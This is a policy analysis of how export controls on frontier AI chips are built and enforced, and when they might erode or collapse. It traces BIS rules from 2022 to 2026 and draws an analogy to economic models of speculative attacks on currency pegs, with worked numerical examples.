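# When international controls on frontier AI chips hold and when they break down

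## How access to frontier AI chips is rationed today

Frontier AI chips are data-centre processors powerful enough to fall under export licensing. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and AI developers use tens of thousands at a time to train and run the most capable systems. Since October 2022 the United States, with help from a few allies, has decided which countries and companies may buy them. An access regime is the set of rules, licences and understandings that governments use to decide who gets the chips, how many and on what terms. Its target is the country its makers want to hold back, at present mainly China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers the American rules.

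BIS has changed those rules every year since 2022, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. Whether such a regime can last depends partly on how companies make the chips and partly on the interests of the governments and firms whose cooperation it needs.

### Why governments can ration chips

A government that wants to limit what others do with AI could try to restrict data, algorithms, skilled people or computing power ("compute"). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for choosing compute. Large training runs need thousands of chips, housed in buildings that draw enough power for outsiders to find them. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and read their performance from a specification sheet. Very few firms make them. Data and algorithms lack most of these advantages. Anyone can copy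 a published algorithm, for example, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images do not show what its chips are computing.

Chips also become outdated quickly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the peak speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI work, doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s to 2025. At that pace, a three-year-old chip runs at about a quarter of the speed of the newest one. The research group Epoch AI had earlier found slower growth, 36% a year rather than 62%, because it counted a wider range of devices. At either rate, a stockpile of chips loses much of its value within a few years, so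 halting new sales has an effect even if nobody recovers the chips already sold. Rapid improvement also makes the rules harder to write, because a fixed performance limit covers more of the market every year.

### The supply chain and its chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of production controlled by so few firms that withholding it stops the later stages. Making an AI chip involves several, starting with the electronic design automation software that engineers use to lay out the circuit. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin puts the American share of the market for this software at 96%, based on data from about 2021. MacroPolo names Cadence and Synopsys as the key suppliers. Lin adds that software and designs are easier to transfer than machines, which may make this stage harder to control over the long term.

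A factory then prints the circuit on silicon wafers. For the finest patterns it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost some $150 million each and are built only by the Dutch company ASML. ASML also makes most of the less advanced deep ultraviolet immersion scanners, with Nikon of Japan holding 9% of that market. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, reportedly used this older type of equipment to make 7-nanometre chips. Factories also need tools for steps other than lithography. By Lin's figures, two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, supply 96% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material, while American firms dominate the market for most of the tools that deposit thin films.

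Very few companies can run such a factory at the leading edge. According to MacroPolo, TSMC of Taiwan makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world market for all contract chipmaking at over 78%. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore.

The finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked to feed it data at high speed. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins processor and memory on a thin silicon wiring layer, a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory took its place during 2025, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to continue through 2027. Leading-edge wafers were easier to get, because the four largest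 American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's capacity and could outbid makers of phones and PCs for more.

The supplier states are the countries whose firms hold these stages: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Since a chipmaker needs every stage, one well-guarded chokepoint can in principle keep the target from making frontier chips at home, even if controls on the other stages fail. It does not keep smugglers from bringing in finished chips, which have already been through every stage.

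The supply chain's concentration is not permanent either. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* shows that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in polishing, etching and deposition between 2019 and 2024, though lithography is still a critical constraint for China. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the narrow supply chain as an asset governments could lose and recommends controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it.

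### The legal tools

The basic tool is the licence requirement, under which an exporter must get permission from BIS before shipping a listed item. BIS defines the list of chips by performance. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that can perform 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, the threshold BIS set in October 2022.

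The outcome of an application depends on the review policy. Officials start out expecting to refuse under a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome, and expecting to approve under a presumption of approval. Under case-by-case review, they start with neither expectation. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the performance thresholds. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip to case-by-case review.

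TSMC makes most frontier chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule fills that gap. Under the rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, as BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The rule covers only specified combinations of item, destination, user and use, but its reach is wide because chipmakers depend heavily on American design software and deposition tools. Using it against allies has drawbacks, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) calls a broad application diplomatically and strategically risky.

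The Entity List names companies that exporters need a licence to supply, and for some of them BIS adds a foreign direct product rule. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that in October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, after which chip factories needed an American licence to send them the chips they had ordered. Listed firms can get around the list by creating new companies, and in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by listed firms. BIS suspended that extension for a year in November 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025).

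### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS cited China's military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, close copies of its controlled chips with slower connections, which it sold legally in China.

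BIS closed that route in October 2023 with thresholds that caught both chips. It now also measures performance density (TPP divided by chip area), which brings in smaller chips that buyers could combine. The same revision, BIS (2023), extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including some in the Middle East and Central Asia through which chips might reach China. It also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. When some exporters asked for longer notice of such changes, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

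On 2 December 2024, BIS announced the next large revision, which extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. It gave memory exporters until the end of the month to comply. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million memory stacks, worth some $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that month.

Most of the world could still buy frontier chips freely when BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have ended that by introducing a worldwide licence requirement, with compliance due from 15 May. It also introduced the first controls on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a think-tank analysis, sets out the rule's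 three groups of countries.

| Group | Members | Access to frontier chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit on chips |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with exceptions |
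| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial |

Chip quantities were measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents, needed only a notification and did not count towards a country's cap. A company from the middle group that met strict security standards could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. American cloud companies with a general authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States, and at least three quarters in the United States and the close allies combined. They could place no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

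CSIS also calculated how quickly the caps would tighten with no change to the text. An allowance of 50,000 H100s provides the same total performance as about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200s, or 13,000 GB300s. A country could stay within its quota and fall further behind each year. CSIS says this was intended to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier.

On 13 May 2025, two days before compliance was due, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Baker McKenzie noted at the time that BIS promised to formally rescind and replace the rule but gave no date for either. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed the rule's status. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the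 press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury read the decision to mean that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. Holland & Knight (2026) expected little practical effect, since GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

BIS formally rescinded the caps and the controls on model weights on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' rental of chips in foreign data centres. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The statute underlying these controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also remains in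 force (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026), so a later administration could bring back caps without a new law from Congress.

### Denying, capping and setting conditions

The Diffusion Rule combined three policies that a government could also pursue separately: denying chips to a target, capping what everyone else may have, and granting access in return for something. The Carnegie Endowment describes the rule as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American exports, and gaining leverage over countries that could lean towards Washington or Beijing.

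Denying China chips and chipmaking tools means that Nvidia and the toolmakers lose Chinese customers, and their governments have to accept the loss. Denial also depends on countries in between, because a chip sold legally in one place can be shipped on to another. The Diffusion Rule capped sales to the middle group of countries partly to leave fewer surplus chips there that could end up in China.

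A cap restricts buyers who have done nothing to provoke it. Defenders of the rule replied that few countries in the middle group would ever have trained a frontier model. CSIS answers that being unlikely to succeed is very different from being forbidden to try, and expects resentment from governments that had planned large data centres, especially Malaysia's. The objection seems politically sound, whatever the caps would have done for security.

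Conditions are easier for a buyer to accept because it gets something in return. The Carnegie Endowment suggests, for instance, that Gulf states should stop investing in China's AI and chip industries in exchange for American chips. But such bargains take up officials' time. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and a system built entirely on bargains would need dozens like it. A bargain also lasts only as long as the chips are worth more to the buyer than what it gave up. Since the rescission, the American regime has consisted of denial and conditions, without general caps.

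### What it means for a regime to be stable

An access regime is stable if every party it depends on would still do better by keeping to it after an ordinary shock. Ordinary shocks include elections, new generations of chips and tariff disputes, but not a war over Taiwan. For each party, let *K* be its expected payoff from keeping to the regime and *C* its expected payoff from its best alternative, assuming in both cases that the others carry on as before. Stability then requires that every party's margin, *K* − *C*, be larger than the amount by which an ordinary shock could reduce it. A stability condition is this requirement applied to one party or one kind of pressure.

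On this definition, the smallest margin matters more than the average. A regime can bring its members large benefits as a group and still fail because one indispensable member does better outside it. Margins also depend on each other. If Japan let Nikon sell China the kind of immersion scanners that the Dutch government forbids ASML to sell there, the Netherlands would still lose the revenue but deny China much less, so it would have less reason to keep its ban.

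The United States is the main party to the controls because it writes most of the rules and has to enforce them. Its support for them can vary even within one administration, and in May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported competing factions on chip exports. The other supplier states have to keep their own controls in line with these rules. Japan and the Netherlands could delay new equipment bans or limits on servicing machines already in China, and Washington has few tools to compel them. A member or supplier defects when it breaks the common rules or quietly stops enforcing them.

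Firms do much of the daily work of applying the controls. They check their customers and decide how close to the legal limit to design their products, as Nvidia did with the A800. The controls also rely on third-country buyers, which are neither suppliers nor targets and depend on the regime for their chips, to prevent resale and keep accepting American terms. CSIS thinks these countries are less likely to rebel openly than to drift away slowly.

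China never agreed to the controls. They can hold without its consent, but only if its efforts to evade them, replace the chips and retaliate remain too weak or too expensive to change what the other parties want.

### How a regime ends

Slow erosion happens when the rules stay in force but gradually lose their effect. One cause is leakage, in which the target gets controlled chips, or the use of them, through smuggling, resale or rental. Another is substitution, in which the target turns to other chips or to methods that need less compute. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery and know-how during the first industrial revolution. The restrictions stayed in law until the mid-nineteenth century, even though they failed to keep the technology from rivals in the United States and continental Europe.

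A sudden collapse happens when several parties change course within a short time, each partly because it expects the others to. The chip controls have not collapsed this way. The Carnegie Endowment's worst-case scenario comes close, with Japan and the Netherlands rolling back their existing equipment controls in anger at American restrictions on allies, and Chinese chipmakers catching up rapidly.

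A control is deliberately abandoned when the government responsible for it decides to end it. The Diffusion Rule ended this way, before any exporter had to comply with it. Industry and partner governments had protested loudly, but smuggling had not weakened the rule and no ally had stopped cooperating. The disputed caps were therefore never tested in practice, so the rule's end is poor evidence of how long buyers would have tolerated them.

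A control can stop being useful long before or long after it legally ends. The licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries dates from November 2023. The Diffusion Rule moved it into a different part of the regulations, and when BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, some exporters asked whether the old one still applied. BIS confirmed that it did a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). By then, Quartz (2026) reported, the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had already obtained advanced Nvidia chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. FDD (2026), a think tank critical of the administration's enforcement, took the guidance as a sign that American firms had made such sales. The guidance does not establish that, but it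 does show that exporters were unsure about a rule that had legally been in force throughout.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies a more general weakness. Chip controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and keep restricted users out of the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Whether a regime still achieves its aim therefore depends on the compute gap, the ratio between the compute available inside the regime and the compute available to the target. Licensing records are not enough to measure this gap because they omit smuggled chips.

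## How currency pegs collapse, and what carries over to chips

A currency peg is a government's promise to hold its currency at a fixed price in another currency or in gold. When holders of the currency want to sell, the central bank keeps this promise by buying it at the official price with its reserves of foreign currency or gold. Many pegs last for years and then end within days in a speculative attack, when holders rush to exchange the currency for reserves because they expect the peg to fail.

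Like currency pegs, controls on frontier AI chips depend on governments continuing to make sacrifices to keep a promise, and they could erode slowly or collapse suddenly. Economists have developed three generations of models to explain how pegs fail. In the earliest, a government's conflicting policies use up its reserves. Later models show how a peg can fail because people expect it to, and why small differences in what people know can determine whether it does.

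### A run on a government gold stock

The theory began with a physical good. Salant and Henderson (1978), in *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold*, set out to explain the price of gold after March 1968, when central banks stopped pegging it. In one version of their model, a government owns a stock of gold and offers to buy or sell any amount at a fixed price. Dentists and manufacturers use some of the gold every year, and nobody recovers it. Gold at a fixed price earns private investors nothing, so they hold none, and any who own it at the start sell it to the government at once. The government is then the only supplier, and its stock shrinks each year by the amount used.

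If the government could keep selling gold at the official price until it ran out, the price would jump that day, and anyone who had bought the day before would make a large and certain profit. Investors foresee this and buy earlier. They buy all the remaining gold when there is just enough to supply consumers while the price climbs at the rate of interest from the official level to the level at which consumers stop buying. From then on, gold earns the same return as a loan, so investors are willing to hold it.

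Suppose consumers use 10 tonnes of gold a year at the official price, and their demand falls in a straight line to nothing at twice that price. If the price rises at a 5% interest rate, it takes 13.9 years to double, and consumers use 77 tonnes in that time. A government that starts with 200 tonnes sells 10 tonnes a year for 12.3 years. Investors then buy the remaining 77 tonnes at once, although it would have lasted almost eight more years at the old pace.

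A larger stock postpones the attack but does not prevent it. A government that started with less than 77 tonnes, and had no private gold to add to it, would face an attack on the day it announced the peg. Salant and Henderson concluded that any attempt to hold down the price of an exhaustible resource by selling from a buffer stock must end in such an attack. They expected the same outcome from proposals at the time to stabilise the prices of certain metals.

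Most of the paper deals with investors who fear that a government will sell its gold. In the 1970s governments owned about 25 times the record annual output of the world's mines, and investors knew that they might sell some of it. Suppose gold costs 100, interest is 5%, and there is a 10% chance that the government will sell within a year and push the price down to 60. Investors will hold gold only if they expect a price of 110 if there is no sale, since 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 110 = 105. The price therefore rises faster than the rate of interest while the threat lasts, and it drops when the threat grows. Salant and Henderson found that reports of possible government sales pushed the price down in August 1972 and July 1973, although no official sale took place.

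### Reserves that run down

Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, made a similar argument about currencies, with foreign reserves in place of gold. In what he calls a standard crisis, reserves decline gradually for a time, and then a sudden attack takes the rest, generally well before the gradual decline alone would have exhausted them.

Flood and Kramer (1996), in *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994*, restate Robert Flood and Peter Garber's simpler 1984 version of this theory. In this model, a government fixes the exchange rate and finances its budget deficit with money from the central bank, two policies that cannot both last. Danielsson (2013), in *Currency Crisis Models*, derives the date of the attack using logarithms, which turn steady percentage growth into a straight line.

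The central bank's money (*M*) is backed by domestic credit (*D*), which consists mainly of its lending to the government, and by reserves (*R*), so that *M* = *D* + *R*. Let *m* be the log of the money stock, *d* the log of domestic credit at the start, and *s* the log of the pegged exchange rate. The exchange rate is the price of foreign currency in domestic money, so a higher number means a weaker currency. The model holds foreign prices and interest rates constant and chooses units in which they drop out. Domestic prices then move with the exchange rate, and the domestic interest rate equals the rate at which people expect the currency to lose value. People hold less money when interest rates are higher, and *α* measures how much less:

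*m* − *s* = −*α* × (expected rate of depreciation)

While people trust the peg, they expect no depreciation, so *m* equals *s* and the money stock is constant. Domestic credit still grows at the rate *μ*, so its log reaches *d* + *μt* after *t* years. Because the money stock is constant, each new unit of credit displaces a unit of reserves. Without an attack, reserves would run out after (*s* − *d*)/*μ* years, when credit equalled the entire money stock.

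The shadow exchange rate is what the currency would trade at if the central bank had no reserves left and let it float. The money stock would then consist only of credit, and the currency would depreciate as fast as credit grew. Putting both facts into the money equation gives:

shadow rate = *d* + *μt* + *αμ*

The attack comes when the shadow rate reaches the peg. If speculators bought the reserves earlier, the currency would float at a stronger rate than the peg and they would lose money. If they waited longer, the currency would drop the moment the reserves were gone, and anyone who had bought just before the others would make an instant profit. Each speculator would therefore try to move first, which brings the attack forward until the profit disappears. Setting the shadow rate equal to *s* gives the date:

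*T* = (*s* − *d*)/*μ* − *α*

Suppose credit makes up half of the money stock at the start, *μ* is 0.10 a year and *α* is 2. Then *s* − *d* is the log of 2, or 0.693, and reserves would run out after 6.9 years without an attack. The attack comes after 4.9 years, when reserves have fallen from 50% of the money stock to 18%, and speculators take all the remaining reserves at once. They take this much because once the currency floats, it loses 10% a year and interest rates rise to match, so people want to hold about 18% less money and exchange the excess for reserves.

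Faster credit growth brings the attack forward and makes it larger:

| Credit growth a year (*μ*) | Reserves would run out after | Attack comes after | Reserves taken in the attack, as a share of the money stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9 years | 11.9 years | 10% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 years | 4.9 years | 18% |
| 0.20 | 3.5 years | 1.5 years | 33% |
| 0.35 | 2.0 years | At once | 50% |

A central bank can thus look safe shortly before an attack. In the third row, it still has two thirds of its original reserves on the day it loses them. Flood and Kramer note that the same reasoning applies if the bank stops defending the peg at a minimum level of reserves above zero.

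Danielsson treats Argentina as a classic case. In 1991 its government tied the peso to the dollar at one to one but never got its budget under control. The government defaulted in December 2001 and gave up the peg the following month. By the end of 2002 a dollar cost about 3.4 pesos.

Greece had a similar conflict between policies in May 1994, but the attack on its currency failed. The Bank of Greece was letting the drachma depreciate only slowly, to hold down inflation, while the government ran large deficits. Rumours of a devaluation spread shortly before Greece lifted its remaining controls on short-term capital. In a single week the bank spent about $1 billion, roughly a quarter of its liquid reserves. It then raised its overnight penalty rate to 185%, which made it extremely expensive to borrow drachmas and sell them. By mid-June the currency had more than recovered its losses against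 the dollar. Flood and Kramer conclude that the attack began because speculation had become cheap, and failed because its cost suddenly rose.

### Pegs that fail because people expect them to

Argentina's peg was in trouble whatever speculators believed. But Maurice Obstfeld argued in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1986) that even a peg that could last forever may collapse if people come to expect it to. In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995), he linked this danger to how much discomfort an attack causes the government.

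His best-known illustration is a game between two traders who face a central bank with high, medium or low reserves. Each trader has 6 units of domestic money and can exchange them one for one for reserves, at a cost of 1. If the bank runs out of reserves, the government devalues, and each unit of reserves becomes worth 1.5 units of domestic money. A trader who does nothing breaks even.

| Central bank's reserves | Result for a trader who sells alone | Result for each trader if both sell | Outcome |
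|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (high) | −1 | −1 | The peg holds |
| 6 (low) | +2 | +0.5 | The peg falls |
| 10 (middling) | −1 | +1.5 | Either |

With reserves of 20, the traders cannot break the peg even together, so selling only costs them the fee. With reserves of 6, either trader can break it alone, and selling is profitable whatever the other does. With reserves of 10, a lone seller fails and loses the fee of 1, but if both sell, each gets 5 units of reserves and gains 2.5 from the devaluation, or 1.5 after the fee. Each trader then does best by doing what they expect the other to do, so the same economy can keep its peg or lose it. Boston University economist Chamley (2012) compares the game to a stag hunt, in which hunters succeed only if they act together.

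Besides spending reserves, a government can defend a peg by borrowing or by raising interest rates to attract money, so the peg's survival also depends on how much economic harm the government will accept. Danielsson presents a model by Laurence Copeland in which the government weighs the harm from defending the peg against a fixed harm from giving it up, such as lost credibility. The harm from defence grows with the square of the sum of two burdens, an overvalued currency and the high interest rates that an expected devaluation brings. Suppose the overvaluation is a burden of 10, and the expectation of a devaluation would add another 10. The harm from defence is then 100 if people trust the peg and 400 if they do not. If the harm from giving up is 250, the government keeps the peg only if people expect it to.

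Britain faced such a choice in September 1992, as a member of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept currencies within bands around agreed rates. Germany had raised its interest rates to contain inflation after reunification, so other members had to keep theirs high too. Britain was in recession, with unemployment above 10%. On 16 September the Bank of England raised its rate from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%, but speculators could reasonably doubt that a government would keep such rates in a recession. The selling of pounds continued, and Britain left the mechanism that evening. The episode cost the country £3.3 billion.

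It is harder to show that expectations alone bring down a peg. Danielsson notes that attacks mostly occur after economic conditions have worsened, and that in 1992 speculators attacked the weakest countries first. He also finds no convincing theory of why people switch from trusting a peg to doubting it. In the middling case of Obstfeld's game, a peg can fall, but we can't use the game to predict when it will.

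### Why small differences in information matter

Speculators could have broken the European mechanism at least two years before they did, and the Mexican peso perhaps a year before its fall in December 1994. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, cite these delays to argue that the earlier theory was incomplete. In Obstfeld's game, both traders know the bank's reserves exactly, and each knows that the other does. In Morris and Shin's model, each speculator instead has a slightly different private estimate of the country's economic strength.

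Economic conditions fall into three zones. In the worst zone, the government abandons the peg even if nobody attacks. In the best, the currency would fall so little without the peg that an attack would not cover its cost. In the middle zone, the currency is "ripe for attack". If everyone sees the conditions exactly, the peg could either survive or collapse anywhere in this zone.

Private readings remove this ambiguity. A speculator with a very bad reading is sure the peg will fall by itself, and attacks. One with a slightly better reading knows that some others probably have very bad readings and will attack, so it joins them. The same reasoning extends step by step to better readings. It also works downwards from the top, where speculators with very good readings hold back and so discourage those with slightly worse ones. Morris and Shin prove that the two chains of reasoning meet at a single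 threshold. The government gives up the peg when conditions are below this threshold and keeps it when they are above.

A speculator whose reading lies exactly at the threshold cannot tell whether most others have better or worse readings, so any share of attackers, from none to all, seems equally likely. If it takes 60% of speculators to break the peg, an attack has a 40% chance of success. An attack that costs 1 is then worthwhile only if a devaluation would bring more than 2.5, and one that costs 2 only if it would bring more than 5. (The paper puts the chance of success at one half in every case, which is right only if it takes half of the speculators to break the peg.) Raising the cost of an attack, as the Bank of Greece did in 1994, therefore protects some pegs that would otherwise fall.

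The model also explains how a peg can fall even when everyone knows it is sound. Each speculator may doubt that the others know this, or that the others know that everyone knows it. News can start an attack by raising such doubts, even if it changes nobody's own opinion of the peg. Morris and Shin therefore stress prominent public announcements, because everyone hears them and knows that everyone else has heard them too. They think the publicity of the $40 billion American rescue package for Mexico contributed more to its effect than the sum did.

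### What the parts correspond to

None of these papers is about export controls, so applying them to chips is an argument by analogy. The parts can be matched as follows:

| Currency peg | Chip controls |
|---|---|
| Promise to exchange money at a fixed price | Promise to keep frontier chips from the target |
| Reserves | Technical lead, plus political willingness to bear the costs |
| Growth of domestic credit | Policies that conflict with denial, and the target's own progress |
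| Speculators | Stockpilers, smugglers and investors in alternative chips |
| Shadow exchange rate | Compute gap that would remain if the controls ended |
| Devaluation | Easier licences, higher thresholds or rules that nobody enforces |

The "reserves" here are a government's technical lead and its willingness to accept lost sales, quarrels with allies and retaliation. While the lead lasts, denying chips still sets the target back. Either reserve can run out first. A government with a large lead may tire of the losses and disputes, and one that would accept almost any of them may find that the target no longer needs the chips. Many central banks publish weekly figures for their reserves, but nobody publishes them for either of these.

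The calculation of when reserves run out is the easiest part to carry over from currency pegs to chips. Suppose the countries inside the regime have eight times as much compute as the target, and governments would abandon the controls once that ratio fell to two. If the ratio shrinks at a continuous rate of 20% a year, it reaches two in log(4)/0.20, or 6.9 years. If the ratio grows, it never does. These numbers are invented, but they show that the date depends on the present ratio, the lowest ratio at which governments would still keep the controls, and how fast the ratio shrinks.

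The subtraction of *α* has a looser counterpart in chip controls. Governments and firms that expect the controls to end have reason to act early. For example, a toolmaker that expects a ban to end in two years has little reason to give up its Chinese customers' goodwill now, and an ally has little reason to begin a costly enforcement programme. No data on chips would let anyone quantify this effect.

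In the Flood-Garber model, the exchange rate does not jump at the moment of the attack, because the shadow rate has by then reached the peg. Chip controls that fail through exhaustion should likewise end when lifting them would make little difference to what the target can do. If a government drops a control that still has a large effect, for example to secure a trade agreement, the control has failed for some reason other than exhaustion.

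### Stockpiling ahead of new rules

Stockpiling is the behavior most like the run on the gold stock. Buyers who expect worse terms after a certain date have reason to buy before it. The memory controls of December 2024 set such a date, and Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers that month.

That would be enough for 875,000 processors that use eight stacks each. The quantity is large for less than a month's notice, and its timing fits the theory. It is weaker evidence of how much the notice added, because some of these stacks would have gone to China in December anyway. A good estimate of the rush would subtract Samsung's normal monthly shipments.

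BIS applied the same reasoning in 2023 when it refused to give exporters longer notice. The refusal suggests that officials expected buyers of chipmaking tools to stockpile, but it doesn't show how much they would have bought. Buyers in China could legally stockpile chips for about a year, while Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 there.

Stockpiles of chips, memory and lithography machines stay useful for different lengths of time. Chips lose their value fastest, given the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. A buyer facing a complete ban may still want old chips, since a slow chip is better than none, but it makes little sense to store them for use many years later. A lithography machine can print new designs for years, as SMIC's reported use of older equipment for 7-nanometre chips suggests. Memory falls in between, because it lets a chipmaker finish processors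 of its own design after the ban begins. Officials therefore have the most reason to give short notice of controls on tools and memory.

Short notice is hard on exporters, who may have goods in transit and contracts to fulfil. A government could reduce the disruption by exempting only shipments under contracts signed before the announcement, or by limiting each customer to its usual monthly purchases during the notice period. Either would protect ordinary trade while making it harder for buyers to stock up before the controls take effect.

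### Where the comparison breaks down

Chip controls are much less vulnerable to runs than a currency peg. A central bank with a peg has promised to sell reserves to anyone who brings it domestic currency, whereas chip controls give nobody a right to buy an H100, and BIS can refuse a licence at any time. Buyers can run on the official supply only when the rules themselves allow it, such as during a notice period or when some chips fall below the performance threshold.

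Governments can also tighten chip controls. A speculator who attacks a peg usually risks little more than the cost of the trade, because the currency is unlikely to rise much if the attack fails. But anyone who builds a business on a gap in the chip rules can lose all of it, as Nvidia did with the A800 in October 2023. Investors in Chinese chips, who are betting that the controls will stay, also face uncertainty. Their risk is like that of gold owners in the 1970s, since the American government could release a superior product onto their market. BIS did something similar in January 2026, when it made H200 licences easier to get. By Salant and Henderson's reasoning, such investors need a higher return, so occasionally loosening the controls may discourage alternatives even if few sales follow.

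A more serious difference is who gains from collapse. Speculators profit when a peg falls, but smugglers profit only while the controls last, because legal sales would remove the high prices they charge. Stockpilers gain if the controls become stricter, and Chinese chipmakers have customers partly because those customers cannot buy Nvidia's best products. All three groups weaken the controls, but none would profit if the controls ended. The main beneficiaries would be the American and allied firms that have lost Chinese customers, and the Chinese companies that want to buy from them. Pressure for a sudden end is therefore more likely to come from lobbying and trade negotiations than from smuggling.

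Attacks on a peg also reinforce one another, because the more speculators sell, the more likely the peg is to fall and the more attractive selling becomes. Smugglers tend to discourage one another, since each new smuggler competes for the same buyers and pushes the price down, unless there are so many that inspectors cannot keep up. Investment in alternative chips can have either effect. Two Chinese chipmakers may compete for the same scarce factory capacity, but each developer who writes software for a Chinese chip makes that chip more useful to the next developer.

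Chip controls would also fail more slowly than a currency peg. The Bank of England lost its peg within a day. A new chip factory takes years to build and may take longer to work well, so the compute gap would close slowly even if every investor decided to build at once. Governments would have time to respond, but they could not easily reverse the change, because the new factories would remain after the controls that made them profitable were lifted. A supplier cannot restore a customer's dependence the way a central bank can buy back its reserves after a crisis.

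Finally, both sides' stocks lose value over time. Unlike gold in a vault, stored chips become obsolete, and installed chips eventually fail. A stockpile is therefore a weaker defence against controls, and the technical lead that supports the controls lasts only as long as the supplier states keep developing better chips.

### Expectations among suppliers

The models of self-fulfilling attacks apply best to the governments and firms that must uphold the controls. Their decisions reinforce one another, as the case of Nikon's and ASML's scanners shows. A chip exporter also has more to lose from refusing a doubtful order if it expects a competitor to accept it. Public guidance matters for the reason Morris and Shin give. When BIS published its May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, every exporter learned that its competitors had received the same guidance.

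The margin *K* − *C* is each party's gain from keeping to the regime, assuming everyone else does too. Obstfeld's intermediate case shows why a positive margin is not enough to keep the regime in place, because a party that prefers to stay while the others stay may change its mind once it expects them to leave.

Suppose five identical supplier countries are each unsure what the others will do. Each gains 4 by staying if all the others stay, and each departure by another country reduces that gain by 3. The gain from staying is therefore 4, 1, −2, −5 or −8, depending on whether zero, one, two, three or four others leave. A country at Morris and Shin's threshold would treat these five cases as equally likely. Its average gain from staying would be −2, so it would leave, although all five countries would do better if they all stayed. If each departure reduced the gain by only 1.5, the five values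 would be 4, 2.5, 1, −0.5 and −2. Their average would be +1, so the country would stay.

Real supplier states differ greatly. The Netherlands can deny China EUV machines even if every other country gives up, so its margin depends less on what the others do. Still, the example shows that stability requires more than a positive margin. Each party the regime needs must be better off staying even when it seriously doubts that the others will. Governments can meet this condition by raising the gain from staying or by reducing how much each member loses when another leaves.

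## The conflict between selling chips widely and keeping them scarce

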